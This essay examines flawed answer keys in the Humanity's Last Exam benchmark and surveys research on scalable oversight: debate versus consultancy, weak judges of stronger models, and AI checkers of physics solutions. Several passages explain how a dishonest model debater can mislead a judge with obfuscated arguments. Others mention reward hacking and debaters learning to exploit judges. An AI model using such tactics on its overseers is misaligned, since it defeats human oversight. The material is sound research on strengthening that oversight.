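A metal part that survives one heavy load can still crack after a million lighter ones. Basquin's law relates the size of a repeated load, *S*, to the number of cycles the part survives, *N*:

*S* = *A* × *N*^(−*b*)

Engineers measure *A* and *b* for each material. One HLE question that uses this law also requires a maximum number of cycles but doesn't state one. The question's author assumed 10⁷. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites one published source for that figure and another for 10⁶, and treats the two as equally standard.

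The choice can change the answer. For an invented alloy with *A* = 1,000 megapascals and *b* = 0.1, the load it can bear is about 200 megapascals at 10⁷ cycles and 251 at 10⁶. HLE's grader allows only a small margin of error in numerical answers, far less than this difference of a quarter, so a solver who chose 10⁶ would lose the mark despite doing all the physics correctly. The physicists dropped the question from their study, though its author could have repaired it by adding "assume a limit of 10⁷ cycles".

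Whoever wrote the question about closed syllables in Psalm 104 tried to prevent this problem by naming the scholars to follow. Without those names, a solver could defend more than one answer, because sources divide the word for "your rebuke" differently. Introductory grammars usually divide it as *ga-a-ra-te-kha*, with no closed syllable. Geoffrey Khan, one of the four scholars named, argues that medieval readers in the Tiberian tradition generally left the shewa silent after a long vowel. That gives *ga-a-rat-kha*, in which *rat* is closed.

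Naming the four scholars makes the question partly a test of one school, but the choice is less arbitrary than the choice between 10⁶ and 10⁷. The question is about how a particular group of medieval readers pronounced the text, and surviving manuscripts bear on it. Someone who disagreed with Khan would have to explain the same manuscripts differently. The wording is still loose, because it refers to "the latest research" by scholars "such as" these four. They may not agree on every word, and the key could go out of date if one of them publishes a new view. Citing one book and its year would have fixed that.

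The two repairs also affect what the questions test. Stating the limit of 10⁷ cycles gives the solver the convention but still requires the calculation. Naming Khan only shows the solver where to find the convention, so someone who hasn't read him still doesn't know it. If the author had stated the rule about the shewa, the question would have tested whether the solver could apply it carefully to a whole verse.

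### Keys that rest on the author's experience

*HLE-Verified* also describes a question about speculative decoding, a way of making language models write faster. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens (words or pieces of words), and a larger target model checks them all at once. It accepts each token with probability

min(1, *P*(target) / *P*(draft))

where the two *P*s are the probabilities that the models give to that token. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles, which engineers use as a check that their code works. The ratio is then always 1, so in theory the model accepts every token. The original key was "less than 1".

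The author's reason was that a graphics chip uses different routines to generate one token at a time and to check several at once. These routines round numbers differently, so the same model can produce slightly different probabilities. The expected acceptance rate is the sum of the smaller probability for each token, so any mismatch puts it below 1. For example, if the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.600 and 0.400 in one run and 0.601 and 0.399 in the other, the rate is 0.600 + 0.399 = 0.999.

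The checkers changed the key to exactly 1 because they judged that the question's author had confused hardware noise with a property of the algorithm. Exactly 1 is the better answer if the question is about the algorithm. But an engineer who had run the test would probably have seen a rate just under 1, and would now be marked wrong. The original key seems to describe what happens in practice, and the revision may have replaced one defensible answer with another.

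Other engineers can at least repeat this test. If a key rests on one contributor's unpublished experiment, nobody can check it from the written solution alone. The contributor would have to share the data, or someone else would have to repeat the experiment.

### What the audits counted

In July 2025, FutureHouse published an audit of 321 questions, nearly all of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse used independent experts and Crow, a software agent that searches the scientific literature. FutureHouse found published evidence that directly conflicted with 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. According to Ríos, the literature supported about half of the answers, and about another 20% were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on interpretation. The 3.7-point margin presumably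 reflects uncertainty about the audit's verdicts, since the audit covered too many of the eligible questions for it to be ordinary sampling error.

Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper, which describes two audits of 300 questions each. Reviewers from leading American research universities checked the questions, and question authors could rebut any objection. After the first audit, the team searched the exam for similar faults, such as open-ended formats and answers that relied on rounded values, and removed or revised those questions. The second audit, on a new sample, gave an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count against a question.

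| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published evidence contradicts the key | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | 300 from all subjects | Experts still disagree after the author's rebuttal | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | A set in biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree after review by several people | about 18% |
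| Phan and colleagues | The same set | One reviewer disagrees | 25% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | The key is incorrect or physically impossible | 16% |

Most of the gap between FutureHouse's 29% and the builders' 18% seems to come from the rule for counting a dissent. Phan and colleagues say the single-dissenter rule is close to FutureHouse's method, and it accounts for 7 of the 11 points. The other 4 points could easily come from differences in the questions and the reviewers.

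Both rules have a bias. If three reviewers check a sound question and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will object 14% of the time, but a majority will do so less than 1% of the time. The single-dissenter rule therefore flags many sound questions. A majority rule can miss a real error that only one reviewer knows enough to spot, and a rebuttal gives the last word to someone who wants to keep the question. The true rate of bad keys in these subjects is probably between 18% and 29%, though neither figure is a strict limit.

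The physics rate also depends on what counts as a fault. The physicists dropped 11 of the 99 questions during labelling and kept another 14 with corrected keys. If both groups count, at least 25 of the 99 had a fault.

### The larger numbers in *HLE-Verified*

*HLE-Verified*, by a team at Alibaba, is the only one of these projects that tried to check all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its key and its written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two groups of experts independently proposed corrections for questions that seemed repairable, and the team revised and approved 1,143. It classified the remaining 689 questions as uncertain.

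More than 27% of HLE may be sound, because a question could need revision for a gap in its written solution or a formatting error even if its key was correct. The team also classed questions as uncertain when it lacked the expertise to settle them, and it repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

The test results give a more useful estimate of how many questions changed. The team ran eight models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions, and its results table covers seven of them, with separate scores for the questions whose wording or key had changed. Since the other questions stayed the same, a model's gain on the full set should equal its gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the set. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, which implies that about 26% had changed.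 The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

The team changed the wording or answer key of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. Some of those changes were cosmetic, particularly in computer science, where 95% of the wording faults were in notation or format. But the models gained 30 to 40 points on the changed questions, so many of the changes affected the scores.

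Those gains may be somewhat inflated. The team used a model to help propose repairs and gave it earlier models' responses to the question. Experts made the final decision, but the procedure could still have shifted some keys towards the answers that models tend to give. A fairer check would have experts revise the keys without seeing any model's answer.

The exam now has several corrected versions, including *HLE-Verified*, the builders' HLE-Rolling, and a smaller set of vetted biology and chemistry questions from FutureHouse. Scores on these versions aren't comparable with each other or with scores on the original.

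### Why disagreement is different from error

FutureHouse's audit measured how often answers conflicted with published papers, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* presented the result as a rate of incorrect or misleading answers. The literature is often wrong, and a specialist who has just overturned an old result would write a key that contradicts most published papers. Agreement doesn't prove a key correct either, because reviewers can share the question author's misconception.

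The builders point out that experts often disagree on other difficult benchmarks, as doctors do about complex cases. This is a reasonable defence of the reviewers but a weak one of the questions, because HLE's rules required answers that experts in the field would accept. If qualified reviewers still reject a key after hearing from its author, either the key is wrong or the question has more than one defensible answer, and the rules exclude both.

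### The highest score a sound solver can expect

Let *d* be the share of questions with defective keys, *a* the solver's accuracy on the sound questions, and *g* the chance that the solver's answer matches a defective key. The expected score is

(1 − *d*)*a* + *dg*

If a fraction *d* of the keys are defective, a solver who answers every sound question correctly and never matches a defective key scores 1 − *d*. That ceiling is about 85% if the builders' 15.4% of disputed keys are all defective. For the chemistry and biology questions, it would be 71% if FutureHouse's 29% were all false.

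The ceiling is a little higher if some keys are only one of several defensible answers. A solver choosing between two equally standard conventions will match the author about half the time. If 10% of the keys are false and another 5% depend on such a choice, a perfect solver should score about 87.5%.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4% on the text-only questions, well below any of these ceilings for the whole exam. But if the ceiling is 85%, the model would be answering roughly 72% of the sound questions correctly, so it has less room to improve than the raw score suggests.

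A score above the ceiling would be suspicious. If 15.4% of the keys are defective, a model would have to match at least 35% of those to score 90%. It might do so by guessing the conventions that question writers prefer, by having seen the public answers, or by having learned the same mistake as the question's writer. FutureHouse found that AI research tools sometimes give the ampoule question's false answer of one hour after reading a misleading slide from a pharmacy board meeting.

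False keys could therefore help detect leaked answers. Researchers could take the questions whose keys are provably wrong and count how often each model gives the key's answer without web access. Models trained before HLE's release would show how often a model matches a false key just by making the same mistake as the question writer. If newer models matched the false keys much more often, they had probably seen the keys.

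Defective keys seem to distort scores more than rankings. None of the seven models in *HLE-Verified*'s table overtook another after the corrections, although some gaps narrowed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7 points to 5.

### Bad keys and the trivia charge

The audits can't show that HLE is trivia, because a question's obscurity doesn't determine whether its key is correct. The hummingbird question is extremely niche, but its answer is in a published monograph. The question about projective space tests real reasoning, yet its key is false. False keys are common in mathematics, the subject that defenders of the exam rely on most. Among the mathematics questions that *HLE-Verified* did not accept unchanged, 37% had an invalid answer, close to the 38% in biology and medicine.

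Obscurity makes bad answer keys harder to find because fewer people can check them. Specialists and a literature-searching agent looked for a snakefly that drinks nectar and still didn't settle the question.

The audits support the complaint about private conventions more directly. When two values are equally standard, the mark depends on knowing which one the author prefers, and that is trivia because it has nothing to do with understanding fatigue in metals. But such questions appear to be a minority. The physicists dropped 11 of 90 questions during labelling, and some of those were ill-posed for other reasons, so at most about an eighth were excluded for resting on an unstated choice. FutureHouse's "nuanced" group, at around 20%, is a rough upper estimate for chemistry and biology. No audit gives a comparable figure for the humanities, where conventions probably matter most. Of the humanities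 answers it examined more closely, *HLE-Verified* left about two-thirds to three-quarters as uncertain, either because they depend on a school of thought or because the team didn't have the right experts.

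## Overseers who lack facts and overseers who cannot follow the argument

An experimenter with a sound answer key can check whether an overseer's verdict is right, but not whether an overseer who got it wrong lacked facts or couldn't follow the argument. Most of the early evidence that weaker judges can oversee stronger systems comes from knowledge gaps, which are easy to create by hiding a document from the judge. Reasoning gaps, where the judge can't follow the argument, are the main concern about future systems and are harder to create. If success across a knowledge gap predicts success across a reasoning gap, even the HLE questions that mainly test recall would be good for testing oversight methods. Otherwise, only the questions that mainly test reasoning would help much.

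### Three overseers and three questions

Three hypothetical overseers, none of them a specialist, must each decide whether to accept a stronger model's answer. A librarian has an hour with a search engine and a good library. A retired engineer has a month, some textbooks and plenty of paper, but no way to look the answer up. A journalist can only read the model's explanation and ask it questions.

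They start with the hummingbird question. The model answers that the bone supports five paired tendons, and it cites Zusi's monograph. The librarian finds the total in the monograph and accepts the answer within minutes, perhaps without learning what a sesamoid is. The engineer has no hummingbird to dissect and cannot check the answer. The journalist gets a quotation attributed to the monograph, but models sometimes invent quotations. If someone guaranteed that this one was real, the journalist would do as well as the librarian.

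The next question is which of five solvents turns a new catalyst green, and it rests on one chemist's unpublished experiment. The model's answer is acetone. The librarian finds papers on similar catalysts but nothing on this one. The engineer could test the answer with a laboratory and a sample, but can't work it out on paper. The journalist gets a sensible explanation for acetone, but could probably have gotten an equally sensible one for ethanol. All three have to take the answer on trust. The chemist's results weren't available to the model either, so even a correct answer is only a prediction, and further questioning can't reveal evidence that the model doesn't have.

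The last question is the one about colouring the edges of a cube with three colours so that no face has four edges of the same colour. The model answers 18,192. Its argument uses Burnside's lemma. For each of the cube's 24 rotations, the solver counts the permitted colourings that the rotation leaves unchanged. The average of these counts is the number of different colourings.

| Rotation | Number of such rotations | Permitted colourings that look the same |
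|---|---|---|
| No turn at all | 1 | 423,408 |
| Quarter turn, axis through two faces | 6 | 0 |
| Half turn, axis through two faces | 3 | 300 |
| Third of a turn, axis through two corners | 8 | 66 |
| Half turn, axis through two edges | 6 | 1,962 |

Multiplying across each row and adding gives 436,608, and dividing by 24 gives 18,192.

The librarian can confirm that the model has stated Burnside's lemma correctly, but no book lists these five counts. The journalist can ask the model to expand any row, but then has to follow the expansion. Only the engineer is well placed to check the answer, since a patient person can work through all five rows in a few days.

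Suppose the model had made one mistake in the row for turns about a corner axis. Such a turn leaves 81 colourings looking the same, and the model has to subtract those with a one-coloured face. Nine have one-coloured faces around one end of the axis and nine around the other, but the three in which the whole cube is one colour belong to both groups. A model that subtracts nine twice and forgets to add the three back gets 63 instead of 66, and a final answer of 18,191. That is still a whole number and looks as plausible as the right answer, so the overseer has to check that row to find the mistake.

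The cube example is easy to check, because someone who can program could list all 531,441 colourings and count the permitted ones without reading the argument. Research-level proofs seldom have such a shortcut, and checking a proof may take more than a month.

### Experiments with a hidden text

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They asked people to answer multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and used existing answer keys in place of experts. Some questions came from MMLU. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes to answer these.

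On MMLU, people averaged 57% alone and 75% with the chatbot, which scored at most 66% by itself. On QuALITY, people went from 49% to 77% with the chatbot, which scored at most 67% by itself. Both combined scores were well below the estimated expert scores of 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY. The samples were small, with four people answering 100 questions in each condition. The researchers had excluded one participant per task who did better than the chatbot without help.

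The MMLU questions mainly created a knowledge gap, and the time limit on QuALITY had much the same effect, since participants couldn't read the whole story. The participants' notes suggest that they supplied the reasoning themselves. They learned to trust the chatbot's facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Bowman and colleagues had expected this when they chose the questions. The experiment therefore paired a model that knew more with people who probably reasoned better, which is nearly the reverse of what worries people about future systems.

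A determined person could look up many of the facts in MMLU. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, so that skilled non-experts would fail even with access to the web. This rules out simply looking up the answers, but it doesn't guarantee that non-experts fail because they can't follow the reasoning. A biologist who fails a physics question after an hour of searching may be unable to follow the argument, or may not know which fact to look for.

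The experiments that did most to establish debate as an oversight method hid the whole text from the judge. In a debate, two equally capable experts argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people in every role and recruited most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science-fiction story from QuALITY that the judge could not see. Software verified the debaters' quotations from the story, so the judge knew they were genuine.

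Judges started out close to 50/50. They chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. In an average debate, they saw about 3.5% of the story. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge chose it 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge never got the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, a second expert who has read the same story has every reason to supply that evidence, which is why debate works so well when the judge lacks facts.

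When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage: judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. The model quoted less than people did and often repeated itself. A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from GPT-4-Turbo by generating 16 candidate arguments each time and using the most persuasive one. They also tested models as judges.

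| Experiment | No help (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) | Judge can read the story (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human judges | about 50 | 74 | 84 | about 92.5 (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

Human judges in the second experiment were nearly as accurate as people who can read the story. More persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Michael and colleagues wrote that it wasn't clear how the result would generalise to differences in reasoning. Khan and colleagues listed the same limitation and added that without certified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could make up a story in which its answer was correct.

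Most of the benefit to judges may even have come from the certified quotations. According to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, one of Khan and colleagues' comparisons suggests that judges did better with the quotations alone than with the quotations and the arguments together. If so, the debaters helped mainly by finding quotations that the judge could trust. That helps an overseer who lacks facts, but it wouldn't help one who already has all of them.

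### The same methods with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested this more directly by running the same methods on both kinds of task. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced every question to two possible answers. In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In five others, which included school mathematics, logic and GPQA, everyone had the same information and the judge was a weaker model. The last set combined text and images, and everyone could see both. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as debater and consultant, and four models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, served as judge, all of them now long out of date.

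When a text was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than alone. In the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, this benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters it was judging.

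Whether this counts as transfer depends on the comparison. Debate beat consultancy on the text-only tasks whether or not they had a hidden text, so a ranking of the two methods based on hidden stories would also have been correct for logic and mathematics. But it would have been mostly wrong to conclude from the hidden stories that debate helps a judge get more answers right. Consultancy is also easy to beat when the consultant argues for a false answer half the time.

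Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer to a question from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use it. Each puzzle includes every fact the judge needs, so missing information doesn't explain these mistakes.

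Their two versions of GPQA use the same questions and differ only in the hidden text, but comparing them doesn't cleanly separate a judge's lack of facts from a judge's inability to follow the argument. In one version, the debaters received an expert's written explanation of the correct answer and could quote from it to the judge. That explanation contains reasoning as well as facts, so a quoted passage may give the judge a step of the argument backed by an expert's authority.

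### Experiments with recent models

More recent experiments have produced better results on problems that the judge can see in full. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) changed the format so that no model had to defend an answer it believed was wrong. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic (the same strong model in a separate role) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few example grids. The judge was often much worse at the tasks than the model it was judging. For example, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the grid puzzles alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose solutions it judged, solved 62.5%.

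This comes much closer to a reasoning gap, and the critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. The researchers weighted recognising right and wrong solutions equally when scoring judges, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. Compared with a consultancy in which the proposer argued for its own solution, the critic raised the score by 14 points in one programming pairing (7 with a simpler prompt) and by 14 and 16 points in the two grid-puzzle pairings. Judges improved mostly by approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings, both on programming.

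Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the successful pairings of critic and judge from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the failed pairings, judges checked much less for themselves once they had a critique. As the researchers point out, this is only a promising hypothesis, because the study covered just five pairings.

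It also matters that the critic could point to specific errors. In programming, it could offer an input on which the proposed program fails, and in a grid puzzle, a place where the proposed rule doesn't fit. A judge who could never have written the program can still work through one example by hand. Judges who couldn't follow the full reasoning could therefore check this evidence on its own, much as they might check a citation. Back-and-forth argument after the critic's first statement had no measurable benefit.

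The best evidence on people overseeing a recent model still concerns gaps in their factual knowledge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The participants, who acted as judges, naturally lacked the relevant facts, and no text was hidden from them. The experimenters arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

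Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while it was about 50% with consultancy. The debates evidently corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judging by the percentages, the group probably had 92 people, and in a group that small a gap of 8 points could easily be chance. Judges of the hidden stories did much better. The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but one likely reason is that those judges had certified quotations, while the judges here had only the debaters' word.

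Results were mixed when models acted as judges. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so neither had much left to learn from the debate.

Researchers have also begun to use debate to train models on mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker judge rated a stronger model's work on problems whose answers software could verify. Compared with ordinary training on a model's ratings, training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model wins the judge's approval without getting the answer right. This is encouraging evidence about a reasoning gap, but the gap was fairly mild because the judge and the model had similar designs and training data. The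 researchers also scored only final answers, so a model could have succeeded with a faulty argument that reached the right number. Carro and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) tries to predict how oversight will fare as the gap widens, treating capability as a single quantity. It modelled four games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system and gave the players Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. In chess, a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91% of the available points. At a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deception game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting a backdoor in code and 9.4% for a war game. These estimates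 allow for several levels of oversight, in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. The rates fall further as the systems get stronger.

Those numbers are useful for comparing methods, but they can't settle the question of transfer. A single rating doesn't show whether an overseer loses because it lacks facts or because it can't follow the argument, and two overseers with the same rating could fail on quite different questions.

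### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

In both gaps, overseers have to judge claims they could not have produced themselves. They need many of the same habits whether the dispute is about a story or a proof. A good judge notices when one side has avoided an objection, works out which disagreement would decide the matter, and stays unsure when neither side has settled it. Michael and colleagues argue that a claim becomes more credible when an equally informed opponent had every reason to refute it and couldn't. That argument also applies when no document is hidden from the judge.

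Knowledge gaps are also part of the real problem. A language model has been trained on more text than any person could read, so its future overseers will lack facts whether or not they can follow its reasoning. An oversight method that failed when the judge only needed the right quotation would probably fail at harder tasks, so it makes sense to test methods first on stories hidden from the judge.

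The main reason for doubt, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out in discussing debate experiments, is that hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact. Once the judge sees the decisive passage, they know how to use it. The PrOntoQA debates show what can happen when the judge can't reason well enough to do that. The honest side raised the objection it needed to, and the judge still got the logic wrong.

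This contrast isn't absolute, because judges who lack only facts also miss arguments. Michael and colleagues analysed debates that judges had decided wrongly, and in 38% of them the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. A more attentive judge would have avoided many of those errors, but attention alone won't help a judge who can't tell whether a step is valid even after rereading it.

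The recent experiments suggest that success across a knowledge gap is probably a fair guide to reasoning problems where a critic can reduce the flaw to something small and checkable, such as an input that breaks a program or the one wrong row in the cube's table. A judge who can recompute 81 − 9 − 9 + 3 can settle a dispute about that row even if they couldn't have written the rest. Success across a knowledge gap is a much poorer guide where the critic can't do this, which happens in some arguments because the critic can't locate the flaw.

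### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people about physics. They had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion backed by a step-by-step argument, even one far too long for the judge to read. The debaters would narrow the argument to smaller and smaller parts, with the honest debater choosing the part that contained the mistake each time, until the judge had only one small step to check. This works only if the honest debater can find the mistake.

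They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which one. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other disputes, and nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be fine.

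Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A standard test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater picks some number *X* below the square root and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to *X*.
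2. It has no prime factor between *X* and its square root.

If both claims were true, the number would be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but can't say which without information about the factors that nobody knows how to get. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because the same problem arises at every level.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool anyone in practice, since a judge could learn to reject arguments that divide up a search nobody can carry out. Their physics debates worried them more because, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

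The dishonest debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The claim must also help their case if the judge accepts it. They then look for more claims like it. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater's argument therefore almost certainly relies on at least one false claim, and the debater doesn't need to know which one it is.

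Random checking is a weak defence against this. If an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random finds the flaw 2% of the time. If the conclusion could be false only when 100 steps were wrong, the same 20 checks would find at least one flaw about 88% of the time. Overseers can therefore trust long arguments that would survive a few mistakes much more readily than arguments that a single mistake would invalidate, which include most mathematical proofs.

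This problem doesn't usually arise when a story is hidden from the judge. The honest debater has read the text and can quote the evidence against a false answer once they find it. If they miss the passage, a better debater would find it. But even a very good debater may be unable to locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument, so more skill on both sides doesn't necessarily help the judge.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw

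*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a way around this that doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover can then challenge one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

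Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Those estimates imply one false claim among the ten on average, so the judge has no reason to accept a conclusion that needs all ten. Not knowing which claim is false made the prover's original trick so effective, but here it keeps the prover from successfully challenging any estimate, because 90% is the right figure for every claim as far as either side can tell.

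A prover can try again by hiding another flaw one level down. In the paper's idealised version of the problem, this shifts the estimator's probability by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of claims at each level. With ten claims, the limit is one percentage point. The general version of the protocol also rewards the debaters in every round, so each estimate counts, not only the final verdict.

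This is a good answer to a dishonest prover, but an honest one may still have trouble. If a correct proof has 1,000 steps and a careful estimator is 99.9% sure of each, those estimates imply one mistake on average, which is enough to ruin the proof. The prover can convince the judge only by showing that the steps deserve even more confidence. Barnes and Christiano had already found that honest arguments in physics sometimes needed judges to be at least 99% sure of a single step. Few people can tell 99.9% from 99.99% in an argument they can barely follow.

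## What happens when a checker must judge the argument and not the answer

A solution to the cube problem can contain two mistakes and still reach the right answer. Suppose a model writes 63 instead of 66 in the row for turns about a corner axis, which takes 8 × 3 = 24 off the total. It also writes 1,966 instead of 1,962 in the row for half turns about an edge axis, which adds 6 × 4 = 24. The errors cancel, so the total is still 436,608 and the answer 18,192. An overseer who only compares the answer with the key will accept this solution. If another overseer checks every row and rejects it, an experimenter who marks verdicts against the key will count that rejection as a mistake.

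Real solutions sometimes have faults like this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the study of HLE's physics questions, tested whether AI models detect them.

### Eight models check 237 physics solutions

The researchers removed recall questions and ill-posed ones, which left 79 questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a solution to every question in numbered steps, giving 237 solution traces. For each trace, the researchers, most of them physicists at Durham University, recorded whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first to state something false. A false step counted even if the model corrected it later, but dropping an approach after trying it or leaving out a derivation didn't count.

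Of the 237 traces, 130 had the right answer and no false step, and 83 had a wrong answer. The other 24 had the right answer but at least one false step. These are hidden faults, because checking the answer alone would not reveal them. The researchers planted none of the errors.

Eight models then acted as checkers, ranging from Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, to Claude Fable 5. Each had to decide whether a solution contained an error and name the first false step. The researchers varied what the checkers saw. Some prompts included the reference answer, described either as unverified or as known to be correct, with a warning that a right answer doesn't prove the reasoning sound. In another condition, the checkers gave a verdict and could revise it after seeing the correct answer.

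The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty solutions that a checker flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A checker that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0.5. The last row of the table is for a program that only compares each final answer with the answer key.

| What the checker saw | Balanced accuracy | Share of faulty solutions where it named the right step |
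|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no answer | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| Whole solution, no answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Whole solution and an unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Whole solution and the correct answer | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| The same, after giving a first verdict without it | 0.783 | 0.418 |
| Final answers only (the program) | 0.888 | 0 |

Seeing the correct answer raised checkers' average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the share that checkers flagged rose by 0.299. The flagged share of solutions with hidden faults fell by 0.083, with a 95% interval for the change from −0.196 to +0.030. There is therefore no evidence that seeing the answer helped checkers find hidden faults, and it may have made them slightly worse at it.

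The same pattern appeared when checkers reconsidered solutions they had passed. After seeing the correct answer, they changed their verdict on 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 18.0% of those with hidden faults.

Giving checkers the correct answer also hid differences in their ability. Without it, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528, barely better than chance, while Fable 5 had 0.844. With it, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of the solutions with wrong answers, almost as many as Fable 5's 98.8%. A developer who tested checkers only on those solutions could conclude that the cheaper model was good enough.

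The researchers also looked at the 154 solutions that ended in the right answer, where comparing answers is no help. Average balanced accuracy on these was 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it. These averages include several weak models, so they understate what the best checkers could do, but they are a better guide than 0.796 to how well the panel checked reasoning.

### How a program that reads nothing scores 0.888

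The answer-comparing program checks only the final answer. It flags all 83 solutions with wrong answers but misses the 24 that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, so it catches 77.6% of the 107 faulty solutions. It also passes all 130 sound solutions, and the average of 77.6% and 100% gives it a score of 88.8%. Fable 5 scored lower than that when it read the solutions without being given the correct answer.

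The program does well because wrong answers make up more than three-quarters of the faulty solutions. It would score 0.75 if half of the faults were hidden and 0.5 if all were. A high balanced accuracy therefore means little unless the researchers also report what kinds of faults the test contained.

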